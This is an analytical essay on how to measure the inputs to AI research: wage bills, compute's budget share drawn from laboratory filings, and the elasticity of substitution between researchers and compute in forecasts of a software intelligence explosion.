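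Rising pay can therefore hide the error caused by leaving out compute. *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, a Korean newspaper report, cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that pay for people with AI skills has risen 11% a year since 2019. In the example above, if the 1.6 came only from hiring, an 11% annual pay rise would make the wage bill grow 1.78 times a year. Dividing by that growth rate gives an r of 1.9. If pay rose 44% a year, the wage bill would grow exactly as fast as research input, and the modeller would get the correct 1.31 by luck.

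For the most sought-after researchers, pay has risen far more than 11%. In mid-2025, Meta began recruiting for a new AI laboratory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that some offers were over $100 million for the first year, and cited a WIRED report of up to $300 million over four years. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, compared the offers with the pay of professional athletes and chief executives of large companies.

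The largest reported offer was Meta's to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. It could have reached $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and a strong share price, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Tulloch turned it down, joined Meta a few months later for undisclosed pay, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving.

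In *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a Meta spokesman calls the reports of $300 million packages false. The Korean report adds that Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus. Even if the reported numbers are right, offers to a few stars are a poor guide to a wage bill, which depends on average pay.

Average pay has also become very high. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times in 2025, put annual pay for senior AI research scientists at $3 million to $7 million. Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about 4,000 OpenAI employees received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025. That comes to about $6 billion, more than the $5 billion that *GATE* assumes for all the world's software research at the start of the same year. The comparison is rough,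 because the OpenAI figure includes managers and operations staff. But updating *GATE* with current pay could raise its starting input several times over without adding any researchers.

The right way to model these sums depends on why pay is so high. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers in two successive years and raises their average pay from $500,000 to $1 million, while other highly skilled workers earn $100,000 in both years. Dividing the wage bill by the researchers' own pay gives 100 researchers each year. Dividing it by the pay of skilled workers in general, as Bloom and colleagues do for American research, gives the equivalent of 500 skilled workers in the first year and 1,000 in the second. The second method is right only if the researchers have become twice as productive. If they are simply harder to hire, or have learned to bargain better, research labour has not changed.

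There is good evidence that this talent is scarce. A recruiter quoted in 이's report estimates that only 1,000 to 2,000 people worldwide can build and deploy a large foundation model. Much of what they know about failed experiments and discarded data never appears in papers or code, so other engineers cannot learn it quickly. A recruiter has some interest in making talent sound rare, but the explanation is plausible.

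Some of the money surely also pays for quality. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that the best group for frontier research is the smallest one that can keep the whole system in mind. If he is right, a few excellent researchers may achieve more than a large team, and a headcount would understate the labour Meta has bought. The modeller would then need to adjust labour for quality, but pay is a reliable guide to quality only if it reflects what people contribute.

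The way companies set pay suggests that a wage bill often mismeasures research input. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that OpenAI raised compensation after losing staff to Meta. Paying researchers more to stay in the same job does not make them more productive. In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI pay, 宁 (2026) argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person. On this account, much of the premium is paid for the position, and it would shrink if the bottleneck moved elsewhere, even if the researcher's ability stayed the same.

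Employers also have more revenue to share with employees. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Employees with good alternatives can demand part of that increase, whether or not their research has improved.

Growth in compute can raise researchers' pay. A researcher who cuts the cost of a training run by 5% saves $5 million on a $100 million run and $50 million on a $1 billion run. The idea and the effort may be the same, but the employer can afford to pay ten times as much. When wages rise for this reason, the wage bill partly reflects growth in compute, and a modeller who treats the increase as growth in human effort attributes it to the wrong input.

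宁 cites data showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Its wage bill may have risen steeply even though it ended the year with seven fewer research scientists. Research labour could still have grown if the newcomers were better than those who left, but we can't tell from the wage bill alone whether it did.

Industry pay also draws experts out of universities, as Sanders and Schneier (2026) describe in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*. When a professor joins a company, the company's research labour rises, but the total number of researchers does not. If efficiency is measured across the whole field, research input must be too, and one laboratory's hiring will overstate the growth in that input.

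Even a perfect correction for wages can leave an error in measured research input. Erdil and colleagues cite an argument by Ekerdt and Wu (2023) that researchers who join a growing field may be less productive than the average. If a laboratory doubles its staff at constant pay but the new researchers are only 60% as productive as the existing ones, its effective labour grows by a factor of 1.6, while dividing the wage bill by average pay would give a factor of 2.

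### Correcting a budget for two prices

Wages are an even worse guide to the compute in a research budget. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. That was three times as much as in 2024. In the first half of 2026 it spent almost $9 billion, against $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. These totals include compute for serving customers, so we can't calculate γ from them, but they show how much of an AI company's budget can go to things other than pay.

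Suppose a laboratory triples its spending on research compute while pay rises by 11% and the price of a given amount of computing falls by an illustrative 30%. Dividing spending by pay gives a 2.7-fold increase in compute (3/1.11), but the actual increase is 4.3-fold (3/0.7). The estimate is too low because it adjusts for a rise in pay when the price of compute fell. If a chip shortage pushed compute prices up faster than pay, the estimate would be too high.

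A research budget that pays for both people and compute needs an index of both prices. Cunningham and colleagues derive one by splitting the growth of total spending into the growth of prices and the growth of quantities. Write g_S for the growth rate of the research budget, g_P for that of the price of compute and g_W for that of pay. Research input then grows at:

g_E = g_S − [γ · g_P + (1−γ) · g_W]

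In practice, compute's share of spending is used as an estimate of γ. The two are equal if a laboratory divides its budget as efficiently as possible. If another dollar of compute produced more research input than another dollar of labour, the laboratory would gain by moving money from labour to compute until the last dollar spent on each produced the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories may not do this perfectly, in which case the shares reflect only what the laboratories believe about the value of each input.

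For example, suppose a research budget doubles and half of it goes to compute. If pay rises 11% and compute prices fall 30%, the mixed price index falls by about 12%, and research input grows by a factor of 2.27. Dividing the whole budget by pay would give a factor of 1.8. If efficiency tripled over the same period, the correct r would be 1.34, but the wage-corrected budget would give 1.87. A modeller can therefore overestimate r by adjusting the whole budget for pay alone, even if that budget includes all compute spending.

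Building the right index is difficult. Cunningham and colleagues say that no existing index fits AI research, because compute prices fall rapidly while wages do not. They ask laboratories to publish their own indexes along with their total research spending.

If γ is constant and a laboratory always divides its budget efficiently, compute takes a fixed share of spending. The wage bill then grows exactly as fast as the whole research budget, and a modeller could use it in place of the budget, provided that the modeller corrected it with the mixed price index. Dividing it by pay alone gives the number of researchers, which leaves out the growth in compute per researcher:

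g_K − g_L = g_W − g_P

Under these assumptions, compute and labour grow at the same rate only if wages and compute prices also grow at the same rate. As long as compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, laboratories will buy more of it per researcher, and the labour-only estimate of r will be too high.

The same equation can be used to check the worked example, in which compute per unit of labour rose 2.5-fold in a year (4 divided by 1.6). For the equation to hold, pay would have to rise 2.5-fold relative to the price of compute, which is a 75% pay rise when compute prices fall 30%. If pay rose only 11%, compute's share of the budget would go from 40% to about 51% in one year. In that case, either the laboratory started with too little compute for its staff, or γ did not stay at 0.4.

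## How large is compute's share of AI research?

The γ of 0.4 in the worked example was a guess. Economists usually estimate a number like this from how firms divide their spending between the inputs, or from how output has changed as the inputs grew.

### What a research budget reveals about γ

Suppose a laboratory has $100 million for research, the true γ is 0.6, and managers split the money equally between compute and staff. Spending another $1 million on compute would raise research compute by 2% and research input by 1.2%, while spending it on staff would raise labour by 2% and research input by only 0.8%. The managers should therefore move money from staff to compute until compute spending reaches $60 million. At that point, another $1 million would buy either 1.67% more compute or 2.5% more labour, and either would raise research input by 1%.

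The same reasoning works for any γ. Let P be the price of a unit of compute and W the average pay of a researcher. In the Cobb-Douglas form, an extra dollar of compute raises research input by γE/(P·K), and an extra dollar of labour raises it by (1−γ)E/(W·L). A firm that minimises its costs makes the two equal, which gives:

γ = P·K / (P·K + W·L)

The right side is compute's share of the research budget. If labour and compute don't combine in Cobb-Douglas form, the budget still gives the compute share at the laboratory's current mix of inputs, but that share will change when the mix changes.

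All this assumes that managers can buy as much of each input as they like at a fixed price, and AI laboratories often can't. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. When it uses a chip for experiments, it can't use that chip to serve customers. In the first half of 2026 the company earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, so each dollar spent on serving them brought in nearly $7. That is an average, and the next customer might bring in less, but it suggests that research compute is worth more to Anthropic than the price it pays. If a laboratory spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff, but would pay twice the price for the same chips, the implied γ is 0.75 (120/160) rather than 0.6.

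A shortage of researchers, by contrast, lowers γ. When a laboratory must raise everyone's pay to attract one more person, that person costs more than their own salary. *GATE* assumes that 1% more spending brings only 0.35% more research labour, which makes the cost of an extra researcher about 2.9 times the average wage. With the same $60 million and $40 million, γ would then be about 0.34. That correction is probably too large for a single laboratory, which, unlike the field as a whole, can hire from its rivals.

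A budget that lists only salaries understates the cost of labour when researchers are also paid in shares. A researcher who accepts $300,000 in salary and $700,000 in shares costs the owners $1 million, but such a budget counts only $300,000. The right figure for the shares is their value when the company promises them, because a later rise in their price does not buy any more research. Private companies can postpone recording some share awards until they list on a stock exchange, so even audited accounts may leave out much of the cost.

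Fast growth also makes budget shares a less accurate measure of γ. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute spending in any one year partly reflects what managers expected the year before. Hiring can adjust sooner. A single year's budget might therefore differ noticeably from the split between compute and staff that managers would choose if they could start again.

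### OpenAI's budget for 2024

OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, according to figures attributed to The Information, a technology news site. That would make compute's share 0.59 of the combined $1.7 billion.

Epoch AI traces the $1 billion figure to reports in The Information and The New York Times about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute and $1 billion for research compute. These figures relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI's breakdown covers only compute, so it provides no evidence for the $700 million figure, which is best treated as an unconfirmed report.

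Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, five times the figure in the 0.59 calculation. About a quarter of the gap comes from accounting. OpenAI spread its research compute costs over "multiple years", so the $1 billion is only the part it charged to 2024. Epoch AI assumes a two-year schedule, which would mean OpenAI actually spent $2 billion that year.

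The other $3 billion of the gap is what OpenAI calls training compute. Outsiders do not know how the company separates training from research, but most of the $3 billion cannot have paid for the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that those runs cost about $500 million in total. The largest was GPT-4.5, which used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, it would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of R&D compute spending.

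So roughly $4.5 billion went to trial runs, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Nearly all of this is research compute under Cunningham and colleagues' broad definition of experimental compute. A stricter definition might exclude artificial data made for a particular product, since making it is closer to production than to research.

The table shows how much the choice matters. Its last column doubles the cost of labour to $1.4 billion to illustrate how much pay in shares might add.

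| Compute counted for OpenAI, 2024 | Amount | Compute share with $0.7 billion of pay | Compute share with $1.4 billion of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute charged to the year | $1 billion | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Research compute bought in the year | $2 billion | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| All R&D compute except final runs | $4.5 billion | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| All R&D compute | $5 billion | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The first row is the least reliable, because it compares a full year of salaries with only part of that year's research compute. If the $700 million is right and covers every employee, including people who do no research, the compute shares in the third column are too low. If OpenAI's stock awards were worth several times its salaries, even the compute shares in the last column are too high.

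### Other laboratories, and later years

Company filings have since made the compute side much clearer. None of the totals below includes staff pay, contractors or bought data.

| Company and period | R&D compute | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | a projection, including final training runs |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.2 billion | training, research and the company's own use of its models |
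| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | as above |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | rented compute, including final training runs |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | compute bought from other firms, including final training runs, without Z.ai's own hardware |

The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI, and the Anthropic figures are estimates by Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware took Anthropic's total compute bill and subtracted the cost of serving customers and the maximum cost of free users. Denain and Wu took the MiniMax and Z.ai figures from documents that the two Chinese developers published before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% of OpenAI's in 2024.

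Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from what the leaders have already tried. This was true of MiniMax but not Z.ai. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost they could only estimate as between $5 million and $51 million. But final training runs accounted for at most a quarter of compute spending at all three companies, so excluding them does not change the compute share much.

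Labour spending is harder to estimate. For OpenAI in 2025, the Wall Street Journal's figure is about $6 billion in stock for some 4,000 employees. If final training runs again took about a tenth of R&D compute, $8.1 billion of compute spending remains for research. Counting all the stock as research pay gives a compute share of 0.57, and counting half of it gives 0.73. Including cash salaries would lower both shares somewhat.

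OpenAI's audited statement for 2025, which leaked to the writer Ed Zitron and which the Financial Times verified, shows total costs of $34 billion, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. These figures do not settle how large compute's share of research spending is, because the payments to Microsoft cover inference as well as research, and the total includes sales, administration and other business costs.

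Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. For labour to equal $5.9 billion of R&D compute in six months, those employees, including the sales staff, would have to cost an average of $2.2 million a year each. If the average were $1 million, including stock, compute's share of the combined spending would be 0.69, or 0.64 after excluding a fifth of the compute for final training runs. Both figures overstate labour's share because they treat the whole company as researchers.

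Anthropic's 2025 accounts also suggest a rough lower limit on compute's share. The company spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, leaving $5.3 billion for everything else. In the first half of the year, at least 51% of compute went to training, research and internal use. If that fraction held all year, and all of the other $5.3 billion paid researchers, compute's share would still be about 0.41. It could be lower only if the accounts left out a large amount of stock pay, or if final training runs and internal use took up much of that 51%.

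Companies' internal use of their own AI models makes these totals harder to interpret. When Anthropic's engineers have Claude, the company's AI model, write code for an experiment, the accounts record compute, though the work replaces some of what a person would have done. As this use grows, compute spending becomes a less reliable measure of spending on experiments. Contractors who write and grade training examples also do research work but don't appear in a headcount, and leaving them out makes compute's share look too large.

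There is even less data on Google DeepMind, because its compute is part of Google's. Epoch AI suggests, as a "first-pass guess", that the laboratory uses about half of Google's AI compute, but this is too rough to estimate γ from.

Together, the budgets suggest that γ is between 0.55 and 0.85 at the leading laboratories. The accounts are better evidence of compute spending than of pay, and they don't show how far shortages of chips and staff push the spending shares away from γ. A salary-only model requires γ to be near zero, which would mean that most of the compute spending bought almost no progress.

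### How fast the inputs grow

The error from counting only researchers also depends on how much faster compute grows than labour. In a post on a discussion forum for AI researchers, a forecaster estimated that OpenAI's headcount has grown 2.3× a year since January 2023 and its experiment compute 3.7× a year. The forecaster chose that starting date because hiring sped up around the release of ChatGPT, and measured compute in equivalents of one standard chip, Nvidia's H100, rather than in dollars.

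The logarithm of compute grew 1.57 times as fast as the logarithm of headcount. If γ is 0.6, the bias factor from the previous section is 1.34, so a modeller who counted only staff would overestimate r by about a third. If γ is 0.85, the overestimate would be close to half.

The real error may be larger, because OpenAI's headcount includes product, sales and marketing staff, who have probably become a larger share of the company as it has gained customers. If research staff grew by only 1.8× a year, the bias factor with γ = 0.6 would be 1.74.

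Spending on compute has grown less regularly. OpenAI's R&D compute bill was projected to rise 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025, while Anthropic's rose almost fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Compute prices are falling, but they would have to halve in one year for a 1.8-fold rise in spending to buy 3.7 times the compute. More likely, OpenAI's experiment compute grew unevenly, which would make an average since 2023 a poor guide to any single year.

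### A production function for five decades

Output data might avoid some of the problems with budget data. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Michael Douglas and Sergiy Verstyuk compare long-run progress in AI with American data on computing power and computer scientists. They conclude that a compute exponent of 0.2 and a labour exponent of 0.8 describe about fifty years of progress reasonably well. That would make γ far lower than estimates based on the laboratories' budgets.

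They use the Cobb-Douglas form, with output in place of research input, α in place of γ, and a multiplier, B, for productivity.

For K, they take each year's American investment in computers, divide it by the price of computing power, add up the results over time and subtract what has worn out or become obsolete. Nobody records how much of this stock served AI research, so they assume a constant fraction did. For L, they count people the census lists as computer systems analysts and computer scientists.

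They compare the formula with six measures of output. Two are the yearly numbers of AI papers and AI patents. Three track the best performance in computer chess, image recognition and language modelling. The last is an index they built from 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, much as a stock market index combines share prices. When a new system beats the record on a test, the index rises by an amount that depends on the size of the improvement and on how many systems people have entered for that test. The index also adjusts for how many tests have recently appeared or seen a new record, so it can continue after the older tests have become too easy.

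Douglas and Verstyuk take the 0.2 from the national accounts for 2017 rather than estimating it from any of these series. Pay made up about 80% of value added (revenue minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) in the US scientific research and development services industry. They assign the remaining 20% to capital, which in their model means computing power. The only thing they fit to the output data is the average of B, which moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its slope.

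The 0.2 figure is therefore another cost share, taken from an industry that covers many kinds of research. Douglas and Verstyuk use output only afterwards, to check whether the figure gives a plausible growth rate. They suggest that 0.2 may be an upper bound, because the remaining 20% also pays for things like energy.

The formula explains 88% of the variation in papers and 93% in patents, but only 66% to 79% in the four measures of performance. This check is not very demanding because, as the percentage is usually calculated, a model that grew at half the true rate would still explain 75% of the variation in a steadily rising series.

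The growth rates are more informative. Computing power doubled about every two years, and papers and patents about every ten. With α at 0.2, compute alone would double output every ten years, which matches the growth in papers and patents. But the number of computer scientists also grew, and their weight in the formula is 0.8. If they had doubled every twenty years, for example, predicted output would have doubled about every seven years. That may be one reason papers and patents are mostly above the model's predictions early on and below them in the last decade.

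The measures of AI performance double every 2.5 to 3 years. If compute doubled every two years and labour stayed constant, α would have to be between 0.67 and 0.8 to produce that growth. Douglas and Verstyuk prefer the explanation that the compute devoted to AI grew much faster than computing in general. They cite research on milestone AI systems whose training compute doubled every six months from 2010 to 2022. At that pace, an α of 0.2 gives a doubling of output every 2.5 years. Both explanations fit the performance data, and choosing between them would require a record of how much compute went into AI research.

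Their own evidence shows that the fraction was not constant. Revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, equalled 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

Douglas and Verstyuk also measure something different from what γ describes. A laboratory that trains an unchanged method on ten times as many chips will usually get a better score without discovering anything, so performance records mix the effect of larger training runs with the effect of research. Douglas and Verstyuk note that a single model's performance tends to rise with training compute to a power of 0.05 to 0.15, and they find the similarity to 0.2 encouraging. But that exponent describes the effect of enlarging a training run, and it could be the same however much experiments matter to research, even if they don't matter at all.

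### Can an average from the past describe today's laboratories?

If compute's share of research costs were still 0.2, Anthropic would have to spend four times as much on pay as on R&D compute. That would be almost $24 billion for the first half of 2026, which is more than the company's revenue for the period and equals about $9 million a year for each employee. Compute's share is therefore much higher at Anthropic than it was across American research services in 2017.

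If compute takes 65% of a research budget and γ is 0.2, an extra dollar of salary would buy about seven times as much research as an extra dollar of compute. Someone could still defend a γ of 0.2 by arguing that laboratories buy far too much compute, because their managers believe too strongly in scale or want to impress investors. But managers who spend billions and compete for the same customers would have to be ignoring that difference. A scarcity of good researchers could explain some of it, since an extra hire may cost two or three times the average wage, but probably not all of it.

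It is more likely that γ has changed. When experiments were cheap, more chips would have added little. Today's experiments have to show whether a method works in models that cost many millions of dollars to train. A single estimate of γ for five decades averages over both periods, but forecasters need the recent value.

A study of recent years alone would have to separate the effects of two inputs that rise together. If OpenAI's headcount and experiment compute had grown by exactly 2.3× and 3.7× every year while efficiency tripled annually, a γ of 0.2 with an r of 1.18 would fit that history perfectly, and so would a γ of 0.6 with an r of 0.98. More years of the same growth would not help distinguish the two pairs. But if experiment compute then stopped growing while headcount kept growing at the same rate, efficiency would grow 2.2× a year with the first pair and 1.4× with the second.

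Real growth is less regular, but inputs still tend to rise in good years for ideas, because managers hire people and order chips when research is going well. A statistical fit would therefore count progress that came from the ideas as an effect of the inputs. Douglas and Verstyuk give this as a reason to take α from cost shares, and they add that a few decades of yearly figures, each closely related to the one before, make a small sample. Estimating γ from output would require periods in which one input changed for reasons unrelated to research, for example when a laboratory kept its staff but its data centre was late or it suddenly lost access to chips.

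## Can more researchers make up for less compute?

The compute share, γ, estimated from today's budgets can be used to predict how a little more labour or compute would affect research. It is much less useful once one input grows far beyond the other, because the share can then change, depending on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose γ is 0.6 and research compute stays fixed. With 10% more labour, research input rises by 3.8% if labour and compute are complements (σ = 0.5) and by 3.9% if they are substitutes (σ = 2). With a thousand times more labour, it rises 1.7-fold with complements, 16-fold in the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1) and about 175-fold with substitutes.

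No laboratory will hire a thousand times more people, but a company that can run AI systems as researchers might add that much labour quickly. Most of the argument about σ is therefore about automated research.

### How researchers save compute

Suppose a laboratory does 100 test runs a month, each using the same amount of compute. Bugs ruin 20 of them, 76 show that an idea doesn't work, and 4 reveal an improvement. With more staff, the laboratory could check the code more thoroughly before each run and choose more carefully which ideas to test. It could also monitor the runs to stop hopeless ones early, and try ideas on smaller models to predict how a large one would behave.

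These savings have limits. Researchers who wrote no bugs and had perfect judgement would carry out only the four successful runs, using 25 times less compute. If they could also shrink each run to a tenth of its size, they would use 250 times less. More thinking could not reduce compute further, because they would still need those four small runs to confirm that the ideas work. The runs may not shrink that far, since some methods improve results only in large models.

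Experiments also take time. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

### What four companies bought as compute got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the way AI companies responded to changing prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per worker when pay rises relative to the price of compute. How much more depends on how easily compute can replace labour. With W for average pay and P for the price of compute, their model gives:

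ln(K/L) = σ · ln(W/P) + constant

If pay doubles relative to the price of compute and σ is 1, compute per worker also doubles and the budget shares stay the same. If σ is 2, compute per worker quadruples and compute's share of the budget rises. If σ is 0.5, compute per worker rises by only about 41% and compute's share falls.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu count 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, although the periods they list add up to only 25. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include staff who do no research. DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts show staff pay for some years, and Whitfill and Wu fill in the rest from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites. For the price of compute, they use rental rates for the chips each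 firm was probably using.

Fitting the equation to these data, with a separate constant for each firm, gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That would make labour and compute strong substitutes. Allowing for errors in the data raises the standard error to 0.66.

Whitfill and Wu also consider that researchers may need larger experiments as the models they are trying to improve get larger. Their second version replaces research compute with the number of experiments a firm could run near the size of its largest models. They calculate this number as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. They then estimate σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and large experiments are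 perfect complements, and extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can run more large experiments.

The same purchases can produce both results. Suppose that pay stays constant while the price of compute falls tenfold and research compute per worker grows 380-fold. This gives a σ of 2.58. Suppose also that training runs grow 1,000-fold. A full-size experiment then costs 100 times as much, because it needs 1,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price. The number of these experiments per worker falls by only 62%, which gives a σ of 0.21. The firm seems willing to replace labour with compute, yet it cuts back on large experiments only a little relative to their rise in cost.

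### The missing data on research compute

Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much research compute each firm used. OpenAI reportedly spent three times as much on training as on research in 2024, so they assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every firm in every year.

If research compute is always a third of training compute, a firm can run the same number of full-size experiments however much it grows, so the number per worker changes only when headcount does.

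The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression for large experiments, because it is an explanatory variable and research compute, part of the quantity to be explained, is training compute divided by three. Subtracting training compute from both sides leaves only headcount to explain. The −0.10 therefore measures how headcount varied with relative prices when training runs were the same size, and provides no separate information about research compute. The overlap also helps explain why this regression appears to fit so well, accounting for 98% of the variation.

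The estimate of 2.58 also depends on the assumption, because it really describes training compute per worker. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that both estimates could be wrong if the ratio has changed a lot, and that the estimate for large experiments could be "badly wrong".

Using the wrong ratio of research compute to training compute would not bias σ if the true ratio were constant, because the constant in the equation would absorb the error. OpenAI's spending suggests that research used several times as much compute as final training runs in 2024, rather than a third as much, but that error alone does not bias σ. But σ would be biased if the ratio changed over time. If research compute had fallen ninefold relative to training compute in the example above, the same method would give a σ of 1.6 for raw compute and 0.7 for large experiments, both much closer to 1.

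Whitfill and Wu repeat the analysis with different samples and methods:

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But with the other calculation of compute prices, the estimate for raw compute drops below 1, which would make labour and compute mild complements. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it can't rule out complements either. The results for large experiments vary less, but every version that keeps the one-third assumption has the same overlap.

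Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ, but σ falls from 2.58 to about zero. This test is less convincing because training compute is already part of what the regression explains.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called these findings inconclusive and said it is still unclear whether researchers need more experimental compute as training runs grow. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an elasticity of 0.61, but this describes how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli accepts that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves it out of the model.

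### A limit of about thirty times

Without a reliable estimate for AI, both sides have argued from other industries. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates how much unlimited labour could speed up research if compute stayed fixed. He uses the same formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, but writes it in terms of ρ, where σ = 1/(1−ρ). ρ is negative when the inputs are complements and zero in the Cobb-Douglas case.

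When ρ is negative, the labour term in the formula shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If labour and compute both start at 1 and only labour grows, research input can never exceed γ^(1/ρ). With γ at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, the limit is 32, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress by only about 30 times.

Davidson assumes a γ of 0.5 throughout. The last column of the table uses 0.7, the middle of the range that laboratory budgets suggest.

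| ρ | σ | Maximum speed-up, γ = 0.5 | Maximum speed-up, γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 2.4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 11 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 35 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

The limit is very sensitive to γ, and a parallelisation penalty would lower it further. If compute already drives most algorithmic progress, extra labour has less to improve.

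In a case for compute limits that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI argues that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy and that, because nobody has a good estimate for AI research, other industries should inform the guess. It cites a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval that puts σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, and argues that this would be enough to stop runaway software progress before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Growiec and colleagues' estimate for research equipment is similar, at 0.7 to 0.8, which implies a limit of 5 to 16 times when γ is 0.5.

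Davidson thinks these estimates exaggerate the problem for AI. Most of them measure what happens soon after an industry adds workers, before it has reorganised to use them well. Studies over longer periods find more substitution, and Davidson cites Jones's suggestion that firms eventually invent production methods suited to the inputs they have. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days. The studies also tend to cover industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could raise it many thousandfold. We therefore have good reason to distrust the exact limits in the table, but also little evidence for Cobb-Douglas over such a range.

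The estimates also describe adding more workers of the same kind, but AI systems doing research might be cleverer and faster than people. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers compared a laboratory where everyone was as good as the median employee with one where everyone was as good as the best. Their median guess was that the second would make progress six times as fast. If so, a sixfold limit looks too low, because better staff alone would nearly reach it, and working faster or in larger numbers would add almost nothing. The comparison is not exact, since real laboratories already employ some of the best people.

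Davidson also objects that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for research experiments. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory with the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs to research would then grow, even if nobody bought more hardware.

A sceptic could object that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of those. Davidson answers that the number of these experiments has fallen, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years. Yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. But labour grew over the same period. With γ at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, ten times the effective labour would make research 2.4 times as fast even if the number of large experiments stayed the same. Steady progress is therefore compatible with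 large experiments and labour being complements, especially as ideas were also getting harder to find.

Davidson also thinks a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is fairly hard to believe. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as designing much better experiments and optimising every part of the software. AI developers might also find a route that needs few large experiments, such as building better tools around an existing model, and they need only one such route to work.

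He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the choice within this range matters little until labour has grown enormously. With γ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour does give similar results, speeding up research 2.8-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2-fold at ρ = 0. But with a thousandfold increase, the speed-ups are 10-fold and 32-fold, which already differ by a factor of about three.

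### Bob and the slow company

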